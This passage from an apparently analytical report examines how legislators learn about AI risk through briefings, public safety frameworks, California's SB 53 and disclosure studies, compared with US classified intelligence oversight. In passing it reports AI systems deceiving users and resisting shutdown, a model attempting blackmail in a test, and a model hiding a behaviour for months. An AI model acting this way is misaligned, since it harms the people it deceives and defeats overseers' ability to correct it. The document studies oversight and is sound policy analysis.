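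There was also no reason to mistrust the facts, because the researchers had checked them and nobody was hiding a dissenting view. A developer might persuade legislators just as effectively with an account that left out testers' concerns, and counting cosponsorships would not reveal the omission.

### ControlAI's meetings with British parliamentarians

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities), has briefed legislators on a scale similar to Zelizer's, but without a comparison group. Leticia García Martínez, who leads the UK work, counts over 150 meetings between September 2024 and February 2026. She reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that 140 of these were first briefings, 126 with parliamentarians in person and 14 with staff only. About 42 per cent involved members of the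 House of Commons, 35 per cent the House of Lords, and the rest the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

ControlAI asked parliamentarians to support a statement that mentions the risk of extinction from AI and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. Staffers and MPs who saw it early on predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". Over 100 parliamentarians had signed by February 2026. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, put the number at 125 on 5 May, after more than 160 meetings. Fortune (2026) reported more than 125 at the end of July.

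These numbers show that the staffers were wrong and that a small group without contacts in Parliament can get legislators to take a public position on AI risk. They do not show how many legislators the briefings persuaded, because a parliamentarian who agrees to a meeting about human extinction is probably more worried than one who ignores the email. Hjort and colleagues faced the same problem, since younger and better-educated mayors were more likely to attend their session, and dealt with it by comparing all the mayors they had invited with all those they had not. ControlAI's count includes no such comparison, so it can't separate legislators the briefing persuaded from those who already agreed. In Zelizer's experiment, a plain count would have credited the briefings with all 41 cosponsorships instead of 16.

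Other factors may also have led parliamentarians to sign. García Martínez mentions sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress, and says that after the first 40 or 50 supporters, parliamentarians began to recruit one another. Constituents also sent over 10,000 emails through ControlAI's website, though the forum post attributes only about 5 to 10 signatures to them. The post compares ControlAI with other British campaigns that collected endorsements, which is a fair way to judge how efficiently it collects them but can't show what the signatories would have thought without a briefing.

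A signature also does not measure understanding, and what legislators do after signing is more informative. ControlAI says its work led to two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. MPs have also tabled an amendment that would recognise superintelligence as a national security threat. To test such claims, ControlAI could randomly choose which MPs to approach first and, some months later, compare their questions and speeches with those of MPs not yet approached. If supporters told their colleagues in the meantime, the comparison would understate the effect.

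García Martínez's account is more useful on what parliamentarians didn't know and what they wanted. Many were surprised to learn that when AI systems deceive users or resist being shut down, no engineer programmed them to. This was public knowledge, but parliamentarians have teams of two to five people and little time to look for technical papers. One interrupted her explanation to ask what a parliamentarian could do about it, so she now brings up possible next steps earlier. Her supporters have since been able to write articles and put questions to ministers because nothing she told them was secret.

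She also warns against changing the message to suit each party, because people will notice. Farrell and Gibbons described how a second audience can discipline a speaker in this way. The effect depends on legislators being free to compare what they have heard.

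## Public documents about AI risk

Much of what surprised British parliamentarians in García Martínez's briefings was already public. How much a public document helps an overseer depends on what it contains and whether somebody competent reads it before the overseer decides.

### What each kind of document contains

A *safety framework* is a developer's standing policy for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own a Preparedness Framework. Such a policy usually names dangerous abilities, sets a threshold for each, and commits the company to test its models and take precautions if one crosses a threshold. An overseer can compare the company's later conduct with these commitments, but the policy contains no information about any particular model.

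Overseers can read a model's system card for the tests the company ran, the results it chose to report and the safeguards it added. In a *risk report*, the developer argues more broadly that the danger from its models is acceptable, sometimes including models that only its own staff use. Outside experts can look for flaws in the argument, but they usually can't check the facts. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) accepts that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if nobody else can check. It considers the incentive to mislead weak, because published frameworks and reports form a written record that regulators can consult if a claim proves false. That record would deter a company that expected the truth to come out, but evidence of a near-miss often never leaves the company.

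Some developers also publish reports on misuse. Anthropic's report of September 2026 described, among other cases, a surveillance system in Mali that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) use the report to argue that companies should be more deliberate and work out who a disclosure is for and what decision it might inform. (Wallace works for the Partnership on AI, which publishes recommendations on disclosure, and Allison-Hope advises it.) A security team can act on such a case directly, while a legislator gets a concrete example and perhaps a reason to ask how many cases the company left out.

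Governments publish strategies containing a president's or minister's instructions to agencies, and legislators can ask a year later whether the agencies carried them out. Committees with access to secrets also publish when they want to persuade people without that access. The House intelligence committee warned in a report that a "failure of imagination" about AI could lead to a disaster like the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to International Business Times' *Not Taking AI Seriously Could Lead To a Catastrophe* (2026).

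A company's policy blueprint is an opening offer in a negotiation over legislation. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes that CAISSI (then still CAISI) should evaluate the most capable models before release, and that large developers should hire independent auditors every year. Under the proposal, CAISSI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISSI missed its deadline. The federal law would replace state laws on the same risks. Overseers can find useful admissions in such a document, such as OpenAI's view that policymakers have little insight into how far AI is already speeding up its own development. They also need to read the details with suspicion. OpenAI wants companies to report safety incidents "involving deployed models", a phrase that might not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face a month later, which happened during a test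 and partly involved unreleased models.

Independent strategy papers and scenarios set out options or describe where events may lead. They draw on public information and their authors' judgement, so an overseer can't learn from them what is happening inside a company. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence modelled on nuclear deterrence, in which each great power would expect its rivals to sabotage any attempt to gain control of the world through AI. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, ends with superintelligent AI causing either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

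### What California requires developers to publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) made two of these documents legal requirements. It applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations (a hundred trillion trillion) to train a model. It places heavier duties on "large frontier developers", which also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

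A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, what it does when a model reaches one, how it reviews the evidence before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, and how it uses outside assessors. The law lets the company choose the thresholds. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the law basically asks companies to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

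The second document is a transparency report, which the company must publish by the day it releases a new or substantially changed model. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report. The company does not have to publish a report for a model that it does not let outsiders use, and it sends its summaries of the risks from internal use to the state in confidence, so the public does not see them.

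The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It covers only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Cyberattacks count only if the model carries them out without meaningful human oversight. In the water-plant example, the developer could therefore argue that an attack directed by a human hacker is outside the definition, and that it need not summarise its findings on such attacks.

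Developers may redact text to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. No official has to approve a redaction beforehand, but the company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. A description such as "We have removed a method for finding flaws in industrial control software, for reasons of public safety" would help a senator's aide decide what to ask about in private. An investigator could later check the full text to see whether the reason was genuine.

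The law bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that a company made reasonably and in good faith. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

OpenAI lobbied against this law in 2025, but asked California to toughen it in August 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face turned out to fall outside the law's disclosure rules (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). One expert told Fortune (2026) that the company may want to help prevent a catastrophe, but that stricter rules could also hold back its competitors. A legislator can still use the proposal after asking smaller developers what it would cost them.

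### How public documents have influenced officials

SB 53 is the clearest case of a public document influencing a law. Its findings credit the call for more transparency in the California report by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, and the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, added the publication rules in July 2025, weeks after the final report came out. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on how much they disclose, reports that its first edition, in 2023, contributed to the EU AI Act's transparency requirements and a bill in the US Congress. Both documents contained something close to a list of requirements that a drafter could copy.

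*Superintelligence Strategy* had a more ambiguous effect. The CAIS Action Fund, the lobbying arm of Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, based a submission to the White House on it, as described in *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration's AI Action Plan RFI*. Among other things, the fund asked for mandatory technology that would reveal the location of advanced AI chips, to make smuggling harder. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told agencies to explore such technology, but did not adopt the paper's central idea of deterrence by sabotage. The paper deserves little credit for the location provision, because other researchers had proposed location checks earlier, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, was already promoting them along with his Chip Security Act at a hearing in June (House Select Committee on the CCP,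 *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025).

At the same hearing, Representative Neal Dunn questioned Anthropic's head of policy, Jack Clark, about two of Anthropic's publications. In one, an Anthropic model had tried to blackmail an engineer in a test scenario. The other showed that a model could behave normally for months before a hidden behaviour appeared. According to thezvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Clark answered that publishing such research was the right practice and that safety testing could reduce the risks. Dunn replied that he was "not sure I feel a lot better". The exchange put a company on the record about its own findings, where anyone could check both the question and the answer, though it did not change the law. Companies' publications can also enter the record without any argument. In September 2025 Representative Eric Burlison submitted a Google article about AlphaEvolve,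 an AI system that designs algorithms (U.S. House of Representatives, *Shaping Tomorrow*, 2025).

*AI 2027* reached politicians partly through journalists. More than a million people read it in its first few weeks, including Vice President JD Vance, according to Rodriguez. The New York Times columnist Douthat (2025) questioned Kokotajlo about it in May 2025, in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. Later that month Vance told Douthat that he had read the scenario. Asked whether the United States should pause if AI began to escape human control, Vance said he did not know, because China might carry on. The administration did not pause AI development. The interview can be read as a failure for the scenario, because Vance could have argued for a pause but returned to the race with China, or as a success, because a single text got a vice president to discuss a pause at all.

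In September 2026, Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee about a statement recently published by Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). In the passage he quoted, Selsam admitted that he barely looked at raw code any more and struggled to engage deeply with the model's explanations. Because Selsam had published this, a witness from another organisation could read it into the record, whereas the senators might never have heard it if he had told an official in confidence.

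Earlier that month Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic after four months and given up his shares, wrote on X that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current employees publicly agreed. Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that within days dozens of members of Congress were calling for urgent action. Representative Ted Lieu pushed his existing bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems, and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI. The House had four days of business left before the November elections, and its Republican leaders gave no sign of treating the matter as urgent. One senior Democrat on a committee told Solender that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

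Coxon's shares made his warning more credible than words alone, but it contained no new test result, and the members who responded most concretely mostly already had a proposal or a cause. Zelizer's briefings had also worked mainly on members who were already sympathetic. The documents that changed legal texts contained requirements that somebody could adopt, much as Brazilian mayors could adopt a reminder letter. However, this evidence covers only cases that left a trace, and nobody has counted the papers that staff opened and forgot.

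Outsiders can also take a public document to a prosecutor. In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework required safeguards against deception and sabotage by a model once it reached a "high" level of cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached that level and that OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place. OpenAI answered that the group had misread the framework, though it called the wording "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). It cited a passage in the model's safety report under which the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work on its own for long periods. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

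A group with no access to OpenAI's systems found a possible violation by comparing two documents. But the law punishes a company for breaking its own framework, and OpenAI wrote both the ambiguous sentence and the later explanation of it. State officials sometimes start with no better information. When the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states wrote to OpenAI in August about the Hugging Face break-in, they relied on news reports and Hugging Face's published technical report.

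### Studies that score the documents

Three teams have graded large numbers of these documents. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the text of 12 frameworks that companies published after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that 16 companies had kept eight promises to the Biden administration. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their models. This edition of the index, published in December 2025, is the newest.

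| Study | Yardstick | Typical score | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues | 65 criteria for frameworks | Median 18% | Anthropic, 34% | Cohere, 8% |
| Wang and colleagues | 30 indicators of kept promises | Average 53% | OpenAI, 83% | Apple, 13% |
| Wan and colleagues | 100 indicators of disclosure | Average 41 out of 100 | IBM, 95 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 |

Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, a nonprofit, and took their criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored 12 companies' frameworks from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion, giving less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". A framework that combined the companies' best passages on each criterion would score 54 per cent, so most frameworks could improve a great deal without new ideas. No company scored above 10 per cent for having a way to discover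 unforeseen kinds of risk, and all scored below 25 per cent on how clearly they defined the amount of risk they would accept.

The low marks partly reflect a demanding standard, since aviation has had decades to develop its practices. The grades also apply to documents, and a company may act more or less carefully than its document suggests. SaferAI had helped G42, an Emirati company, to write the framework that came third. The rankings also depend on the criteria used. Meta came slightly ahead of Google DeepMind here, while another rating site, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent.

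Wang and colleagues awarded a point only if a company's own publications showed, by the end of 2024, that it had done what an indicator required. Companies scored lowest on protecting their models' weights from theft, with an average of 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. But companies have good reason not to publish details of their defences, because thieves could use them. Companies had also promised to share information with governments, and they may lack permission to reveal what they shared. The scores therefore don't show whether a company broke a promise or kept it without publishing the evidence, and this problem is most serious on the subjects for which confidential disclosure exists. Wang and colleagues reasonably conclude that a government should settle in advance how companies will show that they have kept their promises.

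The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was just under 41, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall comes from changes in method. The team rewrote the indicators, by its own account making several of them harder to meet, and added four companies, including the two lowest scorers. But six companies that had been scored before also lost about 15 points on average, with Meta down 29 and Mistral down 37. Some stopped publishing information they used to publish. AI21 Labs, for instance, no longer discloses how much computing power and energy it uses for training.

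The index also contains an encouraging result for overseers. The team had previously searched for information itself, but in 2024 it asked companies to fill in a standard report. Companies then published new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, although the team had no legal power over them.

### What outside readers can check

The main argument for publication is that many people can look for errors, including people whom neither the company nor the government would have chosen. Whether they find any depends on how much detail they have. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) compared 180 cases in which a developer and an outside evaluator both reported a model's result on the same test. The outside evaluators reported 16.6 per cent of the basic information needed to repeat the test, and the developers reported 0.0 per cent. Readers of a system card can usually see that a number is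 surprising, but they rarely have enough information to repeat the test.

Comparing a company's conduct with its promises is easier for the reader. xAI, Elon Musk's company, released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a system card, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues also noticed that the draft framework set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities, that Grok 4 exceeded them in hacking tests, and that the final framework, published in August, omitted them.

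Companies often leave material changes to their frameworks out of their announcements. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected 43 versions of 12 companies' frameworks and followed 710 commitments from one version to the next. Someone who read only the company's own announcement would not have known about 64 per cent of the material changes. The figure dropped to 30 per cent if mentioning the general area of a change counted as disclosing it. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and companies were more likely to leave out a weakening (70 per cent) than a strengthening (52 per cent). An AI model did the first round of coding and no second person repeated it independently, though Zhu's own corrections tended to favour the companies.

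SB 53 does little about this, because it requires a company to justify a material modification but not to list what changed. A company could explain that it had "updated its thresholds to reflect new science" without mentioning that it had dropped an outside review in the same revision. Anthropic has published a marked-up comparison with every revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy since version 2.2, which solves the problem at almost no expense. xAI gave no account of four revisions. A legislature could require all companies to publish marked-up comparisons.

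Vague wording protects a company even when it has hidden nothing. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "as appropriate" attached to decisions as serious as pausing development, and the Midas Project's complaint shows how an unclear sentence weakens an accusation. More precise wording would help overseers, but SB 53 may discourage it, because a company can pay up to $1 million for breaking a clear promise but faces no such penalty if it never made one.

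Developers also choose what to include, and their lawyers have reasons to disclose little. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) examines laws that make companies describe their training data. California's version carries a fine of up to $2,500 per violation, while an honest description could help a copyright owner win a much larger sum, so the paper argues that a company may rationally prefer the fine. SB 53's higher penalties make outright refusal less attractive, but the developer still writes its own summary, and the law does not require the summary to mention testers who disagreed with the conclusion.

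Public documents also take a long time to read. Stelling and colleagues went through more than 100 pages for 12 frameworks and wrote over 100,000 words explaining their marks. The transparency index took its team a year. Legislative offices can't do this work, so they have to rely on people who can, and the results arrive late. By February 2026, Anthropic had replaced the framework that Stelling and colleagues graded.

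The law adds to the delay. It lets a company publish its transparency report as late as launch day and gives it 30 days after changing its framework to publish the new version, so a weaker rule could apparently be in use for weeks before anyone outside the company knew.

Publication can also help competitors and attackers. Several frameworks measure risk relative to what competitors have already released, so if one company relaxes a safeguard and publishes the fact, others can cite it when they relax theirs. An overseer who reads the same documents can at least see this happening. Attackers are a more serious problem, as in the water-plant example. The redaction rule is reasonable for such findings, but the public version then gives a committee little to act on beyond a reason to ask for the rest.

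## Classified briefings in intelligence oversight

A committee that finds a public document too vague can ask for the secret version. American intelligence agencies have briefed Congress on secrets for decades, and some of those secrets have since become public, along with letters, notes and internal records of the briefings. Researchers can therefore compare what members of Congress heard in private with the facts, and see what the members could do about it.

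### The rules on who hears a secret

The Senate and the House each set up an intelligence committee in the 1970s, after revelations that intelligence agencies had spied on Americans. The agencies have to keep both committees informed of what they do. The rules are most detailed for covert actions, which are operations to influence events abroad while hiding the American role. The U.S. Code sets out these rules in *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*.

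1. The president approves the operation in a written "finding", which cannot authorise anything that would violate the Constitution or a statute.
2. The president reports the finding to both committees in writing before the operation starts.
3. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the president may instead tell only eight people: the two party leaders in each chamber and the senior member of each party on each intelligence committee. The usual name for this group is the Gang of Eight. The president must give them written reasons for the restriction, and must give the other committee members a general description.
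4. Every 180 days, the president must either open the finding to both committees or give the Gang of Eight fresh written reasons for not doing so.
5. A president who tells nobody beforehand must inform both full committees "in a timely fashion" and explain why there was no notice.

A president can therefore restrict a secret to eight people as long as he keeps giving reasons. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* traces the arrangement to 1980, when President Carter gave the committees no advance notice of a failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. Senator Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, suggested that a president worried about leaks could at least tell a few members. The law's sponsors expected the eight to decide when their colleagues should hear the rest, but neither committee seems to have written rules for this. In 2009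 the House committee tried to stop the president from choosing who would be briefed. The White House threatened a veto, and in 2010 Congress settled for the written reasons and the 180-day rule.

An even smaller group, the Gang of Four, hears about some sensitive activities that are not covert actions, often intelligence collection programmes. It consists of the senior member of each party on each intelligence committee. According to the Congressional Research Service (2018), briefing this group has no basis in statute or in the committees' rules. A security agency's assessment of an AI model would not be a covert action either, so the deadlines above would not apply to a briefing on it.

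None of these members can veto an operation. They can object, and they can urge their committees not to refill the CIA reserve fund that pays for new operations, but urging this would mean telling colleagues why. Representative Jane Harman, then the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained in 2006 that the Gang of Eight could not take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss the issues with other committee members. The Federation of American Scientists noted in *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress* that the bar on telling committee colleagues seems to rest on convention rather than a binding rule. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in debate, but a member who read a secret aloud on the Senate floor could face expulsion, and the agencies would probably stop confiding in that member, so this almost never happens.

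### An estimate that few senators read

In September 2002, while Congress was debating war with Iraq, members of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked US intelligence agencies for a formal estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. The agencies finished it on 1 October, ten days before the Senate voted to authorise the war, and any senator could read it under secure conditions.

Some years later, The Hill asked the senators who had voted whether they had read the estimate. According to its article *Few senators read Iraq NIE report*, 22 said they had. The offices of 38 said that the senator had not read it in full or could not recall, six senators did not comment, and 30 did not reply. Aides responsible for the document had earlier told The Washington Post that no more than six senators had read past its five-page summary. Senators had a reason to exaggerate by the time of the survey, because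 the war had gone badly, while the aides may have missed some readers. On either count, more than three-quarters of the Senate voted without reading the full estimate.

Those who read at least the summary could learn about important disagreements. The agencies also published an unclassified paper on 4 October. The Senate Intelligence Committee compared the two versions in its July 2004 report on the prewar intelligence.

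| Subject | Classified estimate | Public paper |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium tubes that Iraq tried to buy | The Energy Department thought they were probably not for the nuclear programme | "Some" unnamed specialists thought they were probably for conventional weapons |
| Chemical weapons | The agencies had "little specific information", but thought Iraq probably held at least 100 tonnes and possibly 500 | Iraq probably held a few hundred tonnes |
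| Drones | Air Force intelligence disagreed that Iraq was building them mainly to deliver chemical or biological weapons | "Most analysts" believed that a drone was probably for biological weapons |
| Biological attack on the United States | Iraq might attempt one if the regime feared for its survival, or possibly for revenge | Iraq could deliver biological weapons, "potentially against the U.S. Homeland" |

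The agencies had also removed "we judge" and "we assess" from many sentences, which made opinions read as facts. The official in charge told the committee's staff that he had asked for this as a matter of style, because he did not know whose name would be on the paper and so who "we" would be. His colleagues had a more serious reason for not saying which agencies disagreed. If Iraq learned that American experts thought the tubes could be for rockets, it would know it had a believable cover story.

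That was a reasonable worry, but the omission hid how evenly the agencies were divided. The four agencies that analysed intelligence of every kind split two against two on the tubes. One of the doubters was the Energy Department, which employed the government's nuclear experts. The committee found that the public paper had misrepresented the agencies' judgments and given readers an incomplete picture of the debate.

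The CIA director, George Tenet, was also more cautious in private. In September 2002 he told the committee in a classified session that details of Iraqi training for al-Qaida came from sources of "varying reliability". In an open hearing the following February, he described the sources on training in poisons and gases as credible and reliable.

Senator Richard Durbin had asked for both the estimate and a public summary. He told the Senate in 2007 that he had been angry in 2002 because the public was hearing something different from what the intelligence committee knew, but that his duty of secrecy kept him from doing much about it. He voted against the war but could not tell colleagues or voters some of his best reasons.

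The classified estimate was better than the public paper because it included the dissent, but it was still wrong. Iraq had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, and the committee concluded that the underlying intelligence did not support most of the estimate's main judgments. A senator who read every page would have learned how weak the nuclear evidence was but still believed that Iraq probably had chemical weapons.

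### A senator without advisers

After the attacks of September 2001, President Bush authorised the NSA to eavesdrop without court orders on some international communications of people in the United States. On 17 July 2003 the directors of the CIA and the NSA discussed the programme with the leaders of the two intelligence committees. The same day, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, wrote Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter, which emptywheel (2008) reproduces. He said that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and that the security rules prevented him from consulting staff or counsel, so he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities".

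The programme continued. Rockefeller released the letter in December 2005, after The New York Times had revealed the surveillance. Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, who had been at the same meeting, replied that he had heard no objection from Rockefeller in nearly three years (Los Angeles Times, *Cheney Defends Domestic Spying*). Rockefeller answered that he had made his concerns known from the day he learned of the programme.

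Roberts also rejected the idea that Rockefeller had been powerless, in a statement that The American Spectator reproduced in *Roberts Rakes Rockefeller*. Roberts was partly right, since Rockefeller could have pressed for a briefing of the whole committee or tried to block the programme's funding. But the first request would have gone to the officials who had chosen to keep the committee out, and the second would have required an explanation he could not give. Rockefeller's letter is also better evidence than either man's memory, because he wrote it on the day of the briefing.

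The restriction may have been improper. Dennis Blair, President Obama's first Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate committee in 2009 that neither this programme nor the CIA's interrogation programme was a covert action, so the government should not have limited notice of them to the Gang of Eight. Michael Hayden, who had run both the NSA and the CIA, took a different view of the interrogation programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

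Justice Department lawyers had more effect than Rockefeller. In March 2004 several senior officials prepared to resign because they thought part of the surveillance was illegal, and Bush agreed to change it. They could read the legal papers and argue about them with one another. They could also threaten to resign, which would have embarrassed the president in an election year.

### What the CIA told Congress about interrogation

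Between 2002 and 2008 the CIA held suspected terrorists in secret prisons and subjected some of them to methods such as waterboarding, which makes a prisoner feel that he is drowning. The Senate Intelligence Committee's staff studied more than six million pages of CIA records, and in December 2014 the committee published a long summary of the results. The CIA released its reply, mostly written in 2013, at the same time.

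Committee leaders first heard about the harsh interrogation methods in September 2002, after the CIA had used them on its first detainee. The CIA did not brief the rest of the committee until 6 September 2006, the day Bush publicly announced the programme. By then, according to the study, 117 of the 119 known detainees had entered CIA custody, so the briefings came too late for most members to influence how the agency treated them.

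The two documents disagree over what the briefings conveyed and why. The committee concluded that the CIA had impeded oversight and given inaccurate accounts of how harsh the interrogations were and how much useful intelligence they produced. Its staff compared Hayden's April 2007 testimony with the agency's own records. The CIA admitted that some of its statements were wrong but denied intentionally misleading Congress. Republicans who opposed the study objected that the staff had not interviewed the officials involved. The lack of interviews matters most for judging intent, since records can show that a statement was false without showing whether the speaker knew it.

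Both sides agree, however, that members sometimes heard inaccurate statements in classified briefings. Members could not detect the errors by listening and asking questions. Staff discovered the errors only when they could read the underlying documents.

The CIA and members of Congress have disagreed about when briefings took place and what officials said in them. In 2009 the CIA told Senator Bob Graham, who had chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee in 2002, that it had briefed him on interrogation on four dates. Graham kept a daily log in small notebooks, which showed that only one of the briefings had occurred, and the agency accepted his correction. That same year, Representative Nancy Pelosi and the CIA disagreed over whether officials had told her in 2002 that the agency was already using waterboarding. A 2010 law requires the president to keep a record of which members receive a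 covert-action finding and when, but not of what officials say to them.

After more members learned of the CIA's interrogation methods, Congress passed a bill to limit the agency to those in the Army's manual. Bush vetoed it in March 2008, but Congress made a similar restriction law in 2015, a year after the study came out. The full committee received its first briefing on the day of Bush's announcement, so the effect of telling the committee cannot be separated from the effect of telling the public.

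### Telephone records before and after publication

The NSA also collected records of nearly all telephone calls in the United States, including the numbers, times and lengths of calls but not what people said. The government relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress had to renew from time to time. Members voted on renewing it in 2010 and 2011, so they had a reason to ask what the provision was for.

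Before the 2010 vote, the intelligence committees let every member of Congress read a five-page classified paper from the executive branch in a secure room. Members could not copy the paper or take their notes with them. Senators' personal aides could not hold the necessary clearance, so a senator outside the few committees that handled such secrets might have no one to help. In 2011 the Senate committee offered all senators an updated paper, but the House committee did not pass it on to the House, as International Business Times reported in *NSA FISA Metadata Program*. Representative Justin Amash pointed out that colleagues first elected in 2010 had received neither paper, according to the Washington Examiner's *Justin Amash*.

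A careful reader could have learned the main fact from the paper, which said that companies handed over records of "substantially all" the calls they handled. But it left out that one search gave analysts the full calling records of everyone within two steps of a suspect, which usually meant thousands of numbers. It mentioned technical compliance problems, but not that the court supervising the programme had found in 2009 that the NSA's systems had never been adequately designed to follow the court's rules. It also contained no legal argument that Section 215 allowed this collection.

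Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the intelligence committee, could only hint at what he knew about government surveillance. In a 2011 debate he warned that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how the government had interpreted the Patriot Act. At an open hearing in March 2013, he asked the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir" and added "not wittingly". Wyden knew this was wrong but could not say so in public.

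Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked the programme to journalists in June 2013. Seven weeks later the House came within 12 votes of cutting off the programme's funding. According to Free Government Information, thirteen senators asked the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog, for an unclassified report to allow a "long overdue debate". In January 2014 the Board concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme and recommended ending it. It had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records made a concrete difference to an investigation. Two of its five members thought the government should keep the programme until it had an adequate replacement.

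The Board's analysis also showed that an agency can benefit from a briefing that leaves members of Congress poorly informed, because it can later claim that Congress knew. The government had argued that Congress accepted its interpretation of the law by extending Section 215 while the programme was running. The Board rejected this argument because most members had never been able to read the legal reasoning and could not ask their own staff or outside experts about it.

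After the leak, the House Judiciary Committee held several hearings, one of them classified, and then approved a ban on bulk collection, according to its *04.30.15 Markup Transcript* (2015). Under the resulting USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015, the NSA has to ask phone companies for records connected to a specific search term. The House, which had voted 250 to 153 in 2011 to extend Section 215 unchanged, passed the new law by 338 votes to 88.

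Other things besides publication changed between the two votes. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the programme was illegal, Obama supported the reform, and Section 215 was about to expire. But all three depended partly on the leak. The court could hear the case because the plaintiffs could now prove that the NSA had collected their records, and Obama had been content to run the programme until the public found out. This is the clearest case of overseers doing more with public information than with a classified version of the same facts, although the public information was leaked illegally and was more detailed than the paper in the secure room.

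### Police patrols and fire alarms

In a 1984 article, *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways for legislators to supervise an agency. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators inspect some of the agency's work on their own initiative, looking for trouble. In "fire alarm" oversight, they rely on citizens and interest groups to notice trouble, and respond to their complaints. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer fire alarms, because patrols use up time on matters that no voter minds, while a complaint comes from someone who will be grateful for help.

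People cannot raise an alarm about something they do not know is happening. In February 2013, the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to another surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to intercept their communications. Snowden's leak four months later raised an alarm, as did the newspaper story that led Rockefeller to release his letter. Without alarms, Congress depends on the intelligence committees to patrol for problems.

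In *Eyes on Spies* (2011), the Stanford political scientist Amy Zegart explained why Congress's intelligence committees monitor the agencies weakly. Intelligence brings members few votes, and few interest groups follow it closely. Congress has also limited these committees, for example by restricting how long members may serve on the House committee and by leaving much of the power over intelligence budgets to other committees. Zegart thinks Congress could fix these problems but members have little incentive to do so.

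Clearing more staff and widening the audience should help if secrecy is the main obstacle, as it would have helped Rockefeller, but better access will often go unused if members have little to gain from oversight. The Iraq estimate fits Zegart's account of weak incentives better, since every senator had access and most did not use it. But the vote on the war was among the most important of their careers, so weak incentives cannot fully explain this. Many had probably made up their minds on other grounds, and a document they could not quote was of little use for defending a vote.

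### Secret objections that worked

Defenders of limited briefings argue that some operations would fail, or people would die, if more members of Congress knew about them. Members can still take their objections to the president or persuade Congress to withhold money. The Congressional Research Service says a president would have to think carefully before going ahead despite the leaders' opposition.

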